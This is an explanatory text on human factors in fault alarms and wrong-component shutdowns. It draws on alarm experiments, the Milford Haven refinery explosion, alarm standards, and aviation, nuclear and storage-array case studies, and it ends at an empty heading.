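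An alarm for a common event can be far more trustworthy than one for a rare event. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli dairy where a sensor alerts the control room when a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. Each container empties about 4.8 times a day, while a short circuit causes a false alert only about once in 810 working days, so 99.975% of alerts are true. Operators thought they could correctly judge whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. If they are right about that, an alert still has a 99.8% chance of being correct when the operator believes the container holds milk.

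When an alert says a container is empty, flushing it costs the dairy 5,040 shekels if it is actually full, and checking it costs 750 in lost production if it really is empty. For an operator who doubts the alert, obeying it costs 11 shekels on average and checking costs 748. At these costs, checking would be cheaper only if the chance that the alert was true fell below 87%. Yet when Douer and colleagues described an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk to the shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager, all three put most or all of the responsibility on him.

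### Experiments on the cry-wolf effect

Operators who experience many false alarms may respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In Getty and colleagues' experiment, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

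Matching looks like a poor strategy if the operator cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 25% are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them makes the right decision

0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5%

of the time, whereas someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. But ignoring them all also means missing every real fault, and matching catches a quarter of them. Which is better depends on the cost of a miss.

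Average response rates can also hide what individuals do. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies while an automatic monitor inspected containers of the finished product. The monitor caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The experimenters varied the proportion of bad containers across five groups, so that alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

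In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Average response rates rose with the alarms' reliability, much as matching predicts. But 35 of the 56 participants answered at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 people ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Most of those who answered some responded more often than matching predicts.

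The experiment therefore confirms that people respond less to unreliable alarms, but not that nearly everyone matches their response rate to the alarm's reliability. Manzey and colleagues trained their participants with feedback, showed them the alarm's true record and paid them for correct decisions. These conditions may have encouraged the all-or-nothing strategy, which earned the most money on average.

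The other three experiments let participants check an alarm against accurate data, at the cost of time on their other work.

| Experiment | Participants | Checking an alarm | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | Ignored it |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Checked it |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Checked it |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with an extra task to do | Ignored it |

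When participants could check alarms and had a moderate workload, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In experiment 2, people whose alarms were true 10% of the time made the right decision after 98% of them, compared with 82% for people whose alarms were true 70% of the time. The 70% group trusted its alarms more and checked fewer of them. Checking took time, however, and participants in the three groups with the least reliable alarms sent about 61 supply orders, compared with about 75 for their counterparts in experiment 1.

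Field evidence also suggests that people can work with frequent false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined whether frequent false mid-air conflict alerts made American controllers ignore true ones or respond to them late. Nearly half the alerts in their data were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts showed no sign of neglecting the true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. Like the participants in experiment 2, they had something to check an alert against, because they could follow the aircraft on radar.

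Pilots can usually check an engine alarm against their gauges too. But an engine failure also creates the kind of workload under which the cry-wolf effect returned in the fourth experiment. The students risked only a small bonus, so the effect may differ in size in a cockpit.

Where operators cannot check alarms and missing a real problem would have very serious consequences, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm. Pilots already follow such a rule for collision-avoidance warnings. The rule suits responses that do little harm when the alarm is false, such as a brief climb. If pilots had to shut down an engine at every alarm, they would shut down working engines whenever the alarm was false.

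### Compliance and reliance

An operator can depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds, which is called compliance, or by taking no action while it is silent, which is called reliance. Meyer suggested this distinction in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), after an experiment in which students judged a visual signal with the help of a warning light. He varied the light's accuracy and its distance from the signal. The students partly adjusted to the light's accuracy, but they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment.

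In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer theorized from this distinction that false alarms should mainly reduce compliance and missed faults should mainly reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens found support for this in a 2006 study in which people flew a simulated unmanned aircraft with an imperfect alarm for system failures. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported a year later that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, perhaps because people who lose faith in an alarm also stop trusting it when it is silent.

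The experiments by Manzey and colleagues fit Meyer's account better. In the first experiment, three groups had a monitor whose silence was correct at least 86% of the time, and everyone in them relied on it completely, although the share of alarms that were false differed widely between the groups. However, the experimenters varied only the share of bad containers, so whenever alarms were correct more often, silence was correct less often. This makes the two effects hard to separate, and Manzey and colleagues treated that part of their work as exploratory.

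Reliance matters for fault location because a silent alarm seems to rule out a fault in its component. How strongly silence counts against a fault depends on the alarm's threshold. With the 1% setting in the earlier table, silence divides the odds of a fault by about 100. With the strictest setting, which makes the alarm most trustworthy when it sounds, silence divides them by only about six. An operator who learns to trust such an alarm may therefore be too quick to rule out a component whose alarm is silent.

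### Graded alarms

A designer can give an alarm two or more thresholds instead of one, so that its warnings are graded. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while also deciding whether a set of numbers came from a "signal" condition, and a simulated monitor used colour or synthetic speech to show how likely a signal was. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks, without necessarily adding to their load. Manzey and colleagues report that in later work, people also made better decisions with graded alarms when they had no other information.

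A two-level alarm can combine the 1% and 0.01% settings from the table. Readings above the higher threshold give a "probable fault" alarm, which is true 89% of the time. Readings between the two thresholds give a "possible fault" alarm, which is true less than 2% of the time. Together, the alarms miss only one fault in 100. The danger is that about 16 of every 100 faults trigger only the "possible fault" alarm, which operators have good reason to learn to ignore.

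Graded alarms can also help an operator work out which component is failing. If damage to the left engine sets off the vibration alarms on both sides, the operator cannot tell from two identical lights which engine is damaged, but could if the left alarm read "probable" and the right one "possible".

### From a true alarm to the right component

An alarm that is usually false can still be excellent evidence of which component has failed. Suppose that each engine has its own alarm, with 99% sensitivity and 1% false alarms. If the left one sounds on an otherwise normal flight, it is probably false. Now suppose that loud bangs have already convinced the pilots that one engine is failing, and they start with even odds on which. If the left alarm sounds and the right one stays silent, the odds favour the left engine by

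(0.99 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.01) = 9,801 to 1.

The alarm's record of false alarms justified ignoring it on a quiet flight, but that record has almost no bearing here because the bangs already show that something is wrong. A pilot who has learned to disregard the alarm could therefore ignore the best evidence available. The calculation assumes that a failing engine does not trigger the other engine's alarm. If it often does, the odds will be much less decisive.

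A group alarm is a single light or message shared by several components, such as "cooling pump fault" for a pair of pumps, so it doesn't show the operator which one has failed. It can also hide a second failure, because the light is already on when the other pump fails. Some panels avoid this by making the light flash again for each new fault.

In a process plant, pipes and controls carry the effects of a fault from one part to the next. If a pump slows, the level may rise in the tank that feeds it, the flow after it may drop, and a reactor cooled by the liquid may heat up. Each change can set off its own alarm. The readings behind these alarms may all be abnormal, even though only one alarm concerns the faulty part.

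The first alarm is not always the one nearest the cause. Suppose a worn pump loses 1% of its normal flow every minute, and its low-flow alarm sounds after a 30% drop, which takes 30 minutes. If the reactor that the pump cools has a tight temperature limit, its temperature alarm may sound after 20 minutes. An operator who takes the first alarm as the cause will start with the reactor. The order of alarms depends on their thresholds and how quickly each measurement reacts, as well as on the order of events.

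### The flood at Milford Haven

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can read and act on them. A well-known case preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. This account follows *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator.

A severe electrical storm disturbed several units that morning, and lightning started a fire in the unit that supplied the others. Staff shut down all the Pembroke Cracking Company's units on the site except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. They kept trying to run it when they should have shut it down.

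During this upset, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The control system showed the valve as open, an error similar to the one with the relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and an outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began. The last fires went out two days later.

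The accident injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. In a later guidance sheet, *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), HSE reported that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. If each operator had needed eight seconds to check an alarm, as participants did in the simulated plant, the two of them could have checked at most 165 in that time, even doing nothing else.

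HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but it also blamed poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and displays that gave no overview of the process. The displays matter most for locating faults. Because the valve's indicator showed it as open, the operators might still have looked in the wrong place even with fewer alarms. A display comparing the vessel's inflow and outflow would have shown that liquid was accumulating in it, regardless of what the valve's indicator showed.

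The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven Incident Summary 24 Jul 94* draws similar lessons. It calls for documented operator responses to alarms, few enough alarms for one operator to monitor, and critical high-level alarms on the drums that collect liquid ahead of a flare. Reducing the number of alarms is compatible with adding a missing one, because a flood of alarms can contain hundreds of messages without the one operators need.

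### Alarms as directed attention

David Woods offered a broader explanation of such failures in *The Alarm Problem and Directed Attention in Dynamic Fault Management* (1995). He treated an alarm as a way of directing someone's attention, as a colleague might by pointing something out. The operator is nearly always busy with something else and has to decide whether to interrupt it. A good alarm gives enough partial information to make that decision easily, without first abandoning the current task.

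Alarm floods do so much damage because a serious fault produces the most alarms just when the operator has the most to do, and finding out what each one means takes attention away from the diagnosis. The same message can also be useful at one moment and a nuisance at another. For example, a low-flow alarm is important on a running pump but pointless on one the operator has just switched off.

An alarm that identifies the left engine as failing helps diagnosis more than an alarm that only indicates a problem, because the pilot can compare it with what he already suspects. If he is about to shut down the right engine, he has a reason to stop. A general warning doesn't give him that reason and may seem to confirm his diagnosis.

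### What the alarm standards require

Three documents guide alarm design in the process industries. EEMUA 191, first published in 1999, is a guide by a British-based association of equipment users. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, revised in 2016, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, revised in 2022. The two standards define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator, so a signal that requires no response should not be an alarm.

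The standards therefore require companies to review each proposed alarm, justify it, give it a priority, and document what the operator should do and what will happen if nobody responds. The following figures are the standards' recommended targets, which a company can adapt to its own plant.

| Measure | Usual target or definition |
|---|---|
| Average rate for one operator | About one alarm every 10 minutes |
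| Alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in flood | Less than about 1% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

EEMUA 191 uses a similar average rate. Under its benchmarks, fewer than 10 alarms in the 10 minutes after a major upset is manageable, and more than 100 is excessive. Operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood.

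These numbers measure the operator's load, and a plant could meet all of them with group alarms that never identify a component. The requirement for a stated response helps more with locating faults, because a designer can't easily write a response to "pump fault" without deciding how the operator will find out which pump is at fault. EEMUA 191 lists "diagnostic" among the qualities of a good alarm, meaning that the alarm should identify the problem that has occurred.

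### Suppression and grouping

Engineers reduce alarm floods in several ways. Operators can temporarily silence a nuisance alarm, which the standards call shelving. Designers can program the system to hide alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as low flow from a pump that is switched off. More advanced software uses a cause-and-effect model to group related alarms under one probable cause, so the operator sees "pump A stopped" instead of the 20 alarms that followed from it.

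This solves much of the location problem when the model is right, but a wrong model gives the operator a single confident diagnosis and hides the alarms that contradict it. Because the model favors a single cause, it can also hide a second fault by treating it as a consequence of the first.

Grouping alarms is especially risky after an operator shuts down the wrong component. Suppose two pumps share a load and the operator switches off pump A, believing it is faulty. Pump B then has to carry the whole load, and even a healthy pump sets off its overload alarm in 20% of such cases. A designer might reasonably hide that alarm as a consequence of the shutdown.

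Now suppose that the operator has chosen the wrong pump in 1% of cases, and that a faulty pump B sets off the alarm 99% of the time. In 10,000 shutdowns, the alarm will sound for 99 of the 100 faulty pumps left running and for 1,980 of the 9,900 healthy ones. It indicates a wrong shutdown in only

99 / (99 + 1,980) = 4.8%

of cases. The rule that hides it will therefore be right about 95% of the time, and will look like a success in any review of nuisance alarms. But it will also hide the alarm in 99% of wrong shutdowns, when the operator most needs to see it.

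A safer design would keep alarms from a running component visible after its partner has stopped, even if at a lower priority. Hiding the stopped component's alarms does much less harm, because they are little evidence of whether it was faulty. For other alarms, the software could show its proposed cause alongside any that the cause does not explain, so the operator can see a reason to doubt it.

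## Choosing and disabling a component under time pressure

Misidentifying the failed engine does no damage until someone acts on the mistake. The pilot usually names an engine, closes its throttle and then cuts off its fuel, and a colleague can object at any point. A pilot can reopen a closed throttle in a second, but must restart an engine whose fuel has been cut off. Crews made errors at different points in this sequence in three accidents since 2015, and possibly in a fourth in December 2024.

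### TransAsia 235

On 4 February 2015, an ATR 72-600, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Songshan airport in Taipei with 58 people on board. It crashed into a river about two and a half minutes later, killing 43. The aircraft had an automatic system that responds when an engine loses power during take-off. The system increases the other engine's power and feathers the affected engine's propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. According to the Aviation Safety Council's *Aviation Occurrence Report* (2016), the official Taiwanese investigation, the system activated for engine 2, on the right, as the aircraft climbed through 1,200 feet.

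The activation was spurious. The unit that controls feathering had an intermittent connection to the engine's torque sensor, probably because of bad solder joints, which may have made the system react as if the engine had lost power. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that similar faults had occurred twice before and that the engine's manufacturer had issued instructions to deal with ageing units. Age does not fully explain the faults, because two units failed after only 1,206 and 1,624 flight hours, and the manufacturer had recommended inspecting them at 12,000.

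The automation had cut the thrust of one engine because of a bad signal, but it had left the crew with little to do. The propeller of engine 2 was feathering, the left engine (engine 1) was delivering extra power, and the engine display showed the procedure for a flame-out of engine 2. The captain who was flying began to reduce power on engine 1 five seconds later.

| Time after the automatic feathering began | What happened |
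|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The captain disconnected the autopilot |
| 5 seconds | He announced that he would pull back engine 1. The second pilot, also a captain, told him to wait and cross-check, but the lever had already moved |
| 22 to 27 seconds | The second pilot checked the signs of a flame-out and found the power increase and the automatic feathering |
| About 30 seconds | The captain pulled engine 1 back further. The second pilot confirmed a flame-out of engine 2, and the captain said "okay" |
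| 35 to 37 seconds | With the stall warning sounding, engine 1's lever reached idle and engine 2's went forward |
| 46 seconds | The crew cut off engine 1's fuel |
| 1 minute 29 seconds | The second pilot realised that they had lost both engines |
| 1 minute 42 seconds | The crew began to restart engine 1 |
| 1 minute 49 seconds | The captain said "wow pulled back the wrong side throttle" |

The second pilot did much of what he should have by asking for a cross-check at once, working through the signs and naming the correct engine before anyone cut off the fuel. But the captain was moving the levers while his colleague was still checking, so the check did not guide his actions. The Aviation Safety Council found that the captain did not take in what his colleague told him, and that neither pilot got the information about the two engines that he needed from the other.

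The recording fits a misdiagnosis better than a slip, except for the captain's last remark. He named engine 1 aloud three times over 36 seconds and acted on it each time. Someone also pushed engine 2's lever forward while engine 1's came back, as a pilot would if he thought engine 2 was the good one. But the recorder does not show whose hand moved it, and the captain did say "okay" when he heard the correct engine named, so he may never have held a settled belief about either engine.

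His training record contained warnings about this situation. Another airline had ended his Airbus training in 2010, after its instructors noted unsteady performance under high workload. In May 2014 he failed a simulator check for promotion to captain, and the examiner noted that he did not know the procedure for a flame-out at take-off well enough. He passed after an extra session. That autumn an instructor on the ATR 72-600 noted that he might need more training and told him to check his call-outs for a flame-out at take-off. The Council found that TransAsia had not followed its own procedures when it chose and trained him for promotion.

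The crew also had an earlier chance to avoid the emergency. During the take-off run, the second pilot noticed that the automatic system had not armed, and the two agreed to continue. The Council thought they should have stopped, but the airline had no clear written policy requiring them to.

### The E-11A over Afghanistan

A pilot can ignore a clear message naming the failed engine, as the TransAsia captain did. The crew of a US Air Force E-11A had no such message when they chose an engine to shut down on 27 January 2020. Their aircraft, a business jet converted to relay battlefield communications, was at about 42,000 feet near Kabul when a fan blade broke in the left engine. The broken fan damaged its speed sensor, and the engine's control computer responded to the unreliable signal by shutting the engine down. The Air Force board that investigated the crash found that the crew switched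 off the healthy right engine 24 seconds after the blade broke.

The first caution on the display was for a failure of the left engine's control computer. Most of the squadron's pilots the board interviewed took this to mean a software fault that would not necessarily affect the engine soon. The display would show a flame-out message only when the engine's core had slowed to below 35% of full speed. The board estimated that this took about a minute, so this message, the clearest one, appeared about 30 to 45 seconds after the crew had shut down the other engine.

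The left engine's fan speed gauge, one of the main gauges, was also hard to believe. Its reading dropped to 7.6% and then jumped to 255.9%, an impossible value that a pilot could easily blame on the gauge. The other left-engine readings, such as fuel flow, oil pressure and temperature, fell as they would in any engine that was stopping, while the right engine's stayed normal. With time to look, the crew could have located the fault from these readings.

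The crew may have tried to test the engines. Ten seconds after the failure, they pulled both throttles back, pushed the left one forward, brought it back level with the right, and then pushed it forward again while closing the right. This resembles the test the Kegworth pilots never finished. But the E-11A crew held the first three positions for only about a second each, which the board considered too short to judge an engine's response. The left engine was also already shutting down, so moving its throttle could not change its thrust.

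The test may even have misled the crew. The board's analysis suggests that the nose swung sharply to the right as they moved the left throttle forward and back, which could have felt like a loss of thrust on the right. Seven or eight seconds after they switched off the right engine, the vibration dropped for reasons the board could not establish, and this may have wrongly convinced them that they had chosen the correct engine.

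A civilian crew had survived the same failure in an equivalent aircraft in 2006. Their captain told the board that the shaking was so violent at first that they wondered whether they had hit another aircraft. He said he could not have told which engine had failed without the instruments. The crew took one to two minutes to check the readings before shutting down the correct engine. The vibration on the E-11A was about 25% stronger, which may have made waiting seem more dangerous. This one comparison does not prove that an extra minute would have saved the E-11A, but the later messages would have appeared before the crew decided which engine to shut down.

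The E-11A crew had plenty of time to reverse their action. The aircraft spent about 14 minutes below 30,000 feet, where an engine could restart, and an engine produces usable thrust about 90 seconds after a restart attempt begins. The board thought the right engine would very probably have restarted. Both pilots died trying to land in a field, about 18 minutes after the blade broke.

The crew told air traffic control that they had lost both engines, but they may still not have realized their mistake. If they still thought the right engine was damaged, they would have tried to restart only the left one, and its control computer would have aborted each attempt. The board considered this possible but could not confirm it, because vibration had stopped the voice recorder at the first bang and the flight data recorder lost power after the second engine stopped.

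The pilots' route suggests they expected to restart an engine. Kabul's airport was 17 nautical miles away when the dual-engine warning appeared, and they could have glided there if they had turned within about five minutes. They headed instead for their base at Kandahar, 230 miles away and far beyond gliding range. The squadron's pilots strongly preferred to return to Kandahar, so habit may also have influenced their choice.

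### Transair 810

At Kegworth and over Afghanistan, the crews never correctly identified the failed engine. The crew of Transair 810, a Boeing 737-200 carrying cargo from Honolulu on the night of 2 July 2021, identified their failed engine within five seconds but later lost track of which one it was. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

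Two turbine blades failed in the right engine just after take-off. The pilots heard a thud, felt the aircraft yaw to the right and agreed that the right engine had lost power. That engine still gave some thrust, and the left engine was undamaged. The first officer levelled off at about 2,000 feet and then pulled back both throttles to slow down, the left one first. The captain did not notice, because he was on the radio. He had to declare the emergency three times before the controller understood, which took 1 minute 53 seconds.

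Reducing power on both engines removed the evidence that had identified the failure. The aircraft stopped yawing because both engines were now producing similar thrust. The gauges that best showed thrust measure the ratio of the pressures at an engine's two ends, and their readings reversed, so the engine that had shown the lower ratio now showed the higher one.

| Moment | Left engine's pressure ratio | Right engine's pressure ratio |
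|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Just after the blades failed | About 2.0 | 1.43 |
| After the first officer pulled both throttles back | 1.05 | 1.12 |

The damaged engine now had the slightly higher reading. About four minutes after the failure, the captain asked which engine had the problem, and the first officer answered that the left one was "gone". The NTSB suggested that the first officer may have relied on the lower reading, forgetting that he had caused it himself. The captain briefly questioned the answer, then accepted it. He later told investigators that his colleague "never makes a mistake", and that he had assumed the pilot flying would know the engines better than he did.

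The first wrong action came when the first officer reduced the left engine's power to control speed. The misdiagnosis did not cause this, but it then stopped the crew from restoring the power. The captain advanced only the right throttle, which made the damaged right engine hotter. When its temperature passed the red line, both pilots became convinced that they were about to lose their second engine. The aircraft could not hold its height on that engine alone. The crew ditched in the sea about 11 and a half minutes after the failure, and both survived.

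The left engine did not need a restart. If the captain had pushed its throttle forward, the engine would have produced more thrust, more noise and a yaw to the right, which would also have disproved the diagnosis. Neither pilot suggested this. The airline's engine-failure checklist did not include such a test and gave no help in working out which engine had failed, because it assumed that uneven thrust would make this obvious.

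The checklist included a step to confirm the affected engine before closing its throttle. The first officer twice began reading the checklist aloud, but stopped both times to deal with the hot engine or the falling speed. According to the NTSB, if the pilots had finished the checklist, they might have reconsidered their diagnosis at that step, or they might have gone on to shut down the left engine completely.

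The NTSB attributed the memory failure to workload and stress, and found the evidence on fatigue inconclusive. The captain added to his workload by taking the controls about three minutes into the emergency while still handling the radio. A crew with less to do might have remembered a conclusion they had reached minutes earlier. A written note or a marker on the throttle would have recorded that conclusion without relying on memory.

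### Jeju Air 2216

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 struck birds while approaching Muan airport in South Korea. It landed on its belly a few minutes later, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. Investigators have not settled whether the crew shut down the wrong engine.

South Korean investigators said in a July 2025 update that the pilots had shut down the left engine 19 seconds after the bird strike, although the right one was more badly damaged. A timeline in *Пассажирский самолет столкнулся с птицами при посадке*, from the Kazakhstan news site Мой ГОРОД, puts the shutdown at 08:58:45. Both engines had kept running after the strike, but the right one was unstable and trailing flames and black smoke. The flight recorders stopped at 08:58:50, with the aircraft at about 500 feet.

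Relatives of the victims and pilots' unions objected that the update blamed the crew too early, and the unions pointed out that investigators had found bird remains in both engines. The objection is substantial because an engine can be less damaged than the other and still be failing, and the pilots had to judge the engines in those 19 seconds by what they could see and feel, without the evidence inspectors later found in the wreckage.

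At least three explanations fit these facts. The pilots may have believed that the left engine was worse, which would be a misdiagnosis if the readings showed otherwise. They may have meant to shut down the right engine and operated the left engine's controls by mistake. Or the left engine's readings may have justified shutting it down. The recorders were still running when the crew decided, so their data should help distinguish between these explanations. The recorders captured nothing of the last four minutes, in which the crew turned back towards the runway and landed without the wheels down.

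The concrete structure helps explain why so many people died, but not which engine the crew should have shut down, and an error by the crew would not excuse the structure's design. It held the localiser, an antenna that guides aircraft to the centre of the runway, and the aircraft broke up and burned after hitting it. 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) reports that police sought the indictments in August 2026. *Kes tujuh pegawai dirujuk kepada pendakwa raya* (2026), by the Malaysian broadcaster Awani, explains that police suspect the officials of preparing press statements saying the localiser complied with the rules.

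### The wrong unit or the wrong train

Operators outside aviation often disable the wrong component even when they have plenty of time. Nuclear plants are especially prone to this error because a site may have two nearly identical reactors, each with two or more trains of the same safety equipment. A technician correctly instructed to close a valve can go to the wrong room and find the same kind of valve there. Most such errors are slips, since the technician knows which train he should work on.

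After its 1984 notice about these events, the NRC studied their causes in *An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events* (NUREG-1192, 1986). Its staff identified inadequate labelling of equipment and plant areas as a main contributor, along with shortcomings in training, experience and procedures. Poor labels matter more in a plant than in a cockpit, where a pilot can see both throttles side by side. A technician at one pump usually cannot see the other, so the label may be the only way to tell them apart.

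The NRC's earlier count of 13 new events in a year, when about 80 power reactors were operating in the United States, works out to roughly one reported event for every six years of a reactor's operation. The true rate was probably higher, because plants had no reason to report a mistake that someone noticed and corrected at once.

One error in six years sounds tolerable, but an error on standby equipment can last for days, as it did at Turkey Point. Suppose that one event in ten disables both trains and stays hidden for five days. A reactor would then be without the safety function for

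(1/6) × (1/10) × (5/365) = 0.023%

of the time. If each train is also out of service 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be out together 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. On these invented figures, a mistake that happens at one reactor once in 60 years accounts for more than twice as much exposure as all coincidental outages. Finding errors sooner would help as much as preventing them. If staff discovered each one within half a day, its contribution would fall to 0.0023%.

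### The wrong disk

A technician who replaces a disk in a storage array faces a similar choice. Many arrays spread data over several disks and add parity, extra information that lets the array rebuild the contents of any one disk that fails. An array that has lost a disk, called a degraded array, still works but can't lose another. If the technician pulls out a healthy disk instead of the failed one, the data become unavailable at once. Often the technician can put the healthy disk back, but if it fails in the meantime, the data may be lost permanently.

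Kishani and Asadi modelled wrong disk replacement in *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss of Storage Systems* (2018), using industry reports and records from a data centre with 70 storage racks. They found that leaving this error out of a calculation can underestimate unavailability by up to three orders of magnitude. Human error can also reverse the ranking of two common designs, making mirroring, which keeps a full copy of every disk, less available than parity.

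For example, suppose a company needs to store six disks' worth of data. It needs 12 disks with mirroring or seven with parity. Each disk has a 2% chance of failing in a year, a replacement takes a day to fill, and in 1% of replacements the technician pulls a disk that the degraded array needs. The table gives the expected number of events in 10,000 years of operation.

| Event in 10,000 years | Mirroring (12 disks) | Parity (7 disks) |
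|---|---|---|
| Single disk failures | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| Losses because a second disk fails during the rebuild | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Outages because the technician pulls a needed disk | 24 | 14 |

Without human error, mirroring is about three and a half times safer, because only the failed disk's partner can cause a loss. With human error, it has about 70% more outages, because more disks fail and each failure requires a technician to work on the array. The comparison holds only if technicians tend to confuse the two disks in a pair, because a technician who picked a wrong disk at random would usually take one from a healthy pair, which does no immediate harm.

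Kishani and Asadi found that automatic rebuilding onto a spare disk could reduce the effect of these errors by two orders of magnitude. By the time the technician arrives, the array is no longer degraded and can survive the removal of a healthy disk.

### Speed, checking and reversal

The cases differ most in how long people waited before acting and in what they could do afterwards.

| Case | Misdiagnosis or slip | Time from the fault to disabling the working component | Who checked | Whether it could be reversed |
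|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransAsia 235 | Probably misdiagnosis | 5 seconds to start pulling back the throttle, 46 to cut off the fuel | The second pilot, correctly, but the captain did not wait | The crew tried 56 seconds after the cut-off, too late |
| E-11A | Misdiagnosis | 24 seconds | Unknown | Very probably, for about 14 minutes |
| Transair 810 | Misdiagnosis, after a correct diagnosis | About 2 minutes to bring the throttle near idle, 4 to name the wrong engine | The captain asked but did not test the answer | Yes, by moving the throttle |
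| Jeju Air 2216 | Unresolved | 19 seconds | Not established | Not established |
| Wrong unit or train | Usually a slip | Often no fault and no hurry | Often nobody | Yes, once someone notices |
| Wrong disk | Usually a slip | Depends on when the technician arrives | Often nobody | Often, by putting the disk back |

Haste clearly contributed to the errors on TransAsia 235 and the E-11A, where the crews acted before they had finished checking which engine had failed. It explains Transair 810 less well, because that crew waited long enough to forget which engine it was. The slips in nuclear plants and data centres show that people also choose the wrong component when there is no emergency. Telling operators to slow down would therefore address only some of these errors. Crews that wait also need to keep the evidence, or at least a record of what it showed.

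A second person was present in all three resolved aviation cases, but that person's check failed in different ways on the two flights with usable voice recordings. On TransAsia 235, the second pilot reached the correct diagnosis but could not get the captain to act on it. On Transair 810, the captain asked the right question but relied on a colleague's memory for the answer.

Being able to reverse an action helps only if the operator realises it was wrong. The TransAsia crew realised their mistake with less than 30 seconds left, when they were too low to restart the engine. The Transair crew had a healthy engine at idle for more than nine minutes and could have restored its power by pushing a lever, but neither pilot thought it worth trying.

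## What reduces wrong shutdowns

Most ways of preventing a wrong shutdown take time. A pilot, for example, may read another gauge, ask a colleague or move a throttle to see what happens, while the damaged engine keeps running. Whether these checks are worth making depends on how much harm the fault can do in the meantime.

### When waiting pays

Suppose that a pilot who acts at once chooses the wrong engine 10% of the time. Waiting 15 seconds cuts this to 1%, but adds a 0.5% chance that the fault becomes dangerous. These figures are invented. If the two outcomes are equally bad, waiting carries a risk of

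1% + 0.5% = 1.5%,

against 10% for acting at once.

In every 100 failures, waiting prevents nine wrong shutdowns and adds an average of 0.5 dangerous delays. Acting at once would be better only if a dangerous delay did more than 18 times as much harm as a wrong shutdown. A dangerous delay may well do more harm than a wrong shutdown, because crews recover from most wrong shutdowns. If only two in 27 wrong shutdowns end in an accident, as in the jet data, and every dangerous delay does, the risk of an accident per failure is 0.74% when crews act at once and 0.57% when they wait, so waiting is still slightly safer.

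A longer wait can reduce wrong shutdowns further. The next table is based on the assumption that each 15 seconds of waiting divides the chance of error by ten, while the danger from the fault grows steadily.

| Time waited | Wrong engine | Fault becomes dangerous | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 15 seconds | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 25 seconds | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 60 seconds | 0.001% | 2% | 2.0% |

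On these figures, the best wait is about 25 seconds. Real errors would not keep falling so steadily as the wait gets longer, because a pilot with a false belief about a cue will probably still hold it a minute later.

If the harms are equal, the result reverses when a 15-second delay makes the fault dangerous more than 9% of the time. Few turbofan failures seem to come near that rate. The FAA's *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009) describes training material that the agency and the US airlines' association began developing in 1999. According to the training video, engine failures generally do not require an instant shutdown to keep the aircraft safe. Even in a real fire, the engine housing is separated enough from the rest of the aircraft for the crew to climb to a safe height first. If several engines surge at once, the crew should act promptly, but on one engine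 at a time so that some power remains.

Waiting is riskier in a turboprop because, when an engine fails, the airflow can keep turning its propeller, which then drags on one side of the aircraft. If a 15-second delay just after take-off led to a loss of control in 20% of cases, waiting would carry a 21% risk, against 10% for acting at once. But a 10% error rate is still far too high, which is a good reason to feather the propeller automatically.

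### Testing an engine before stopping it

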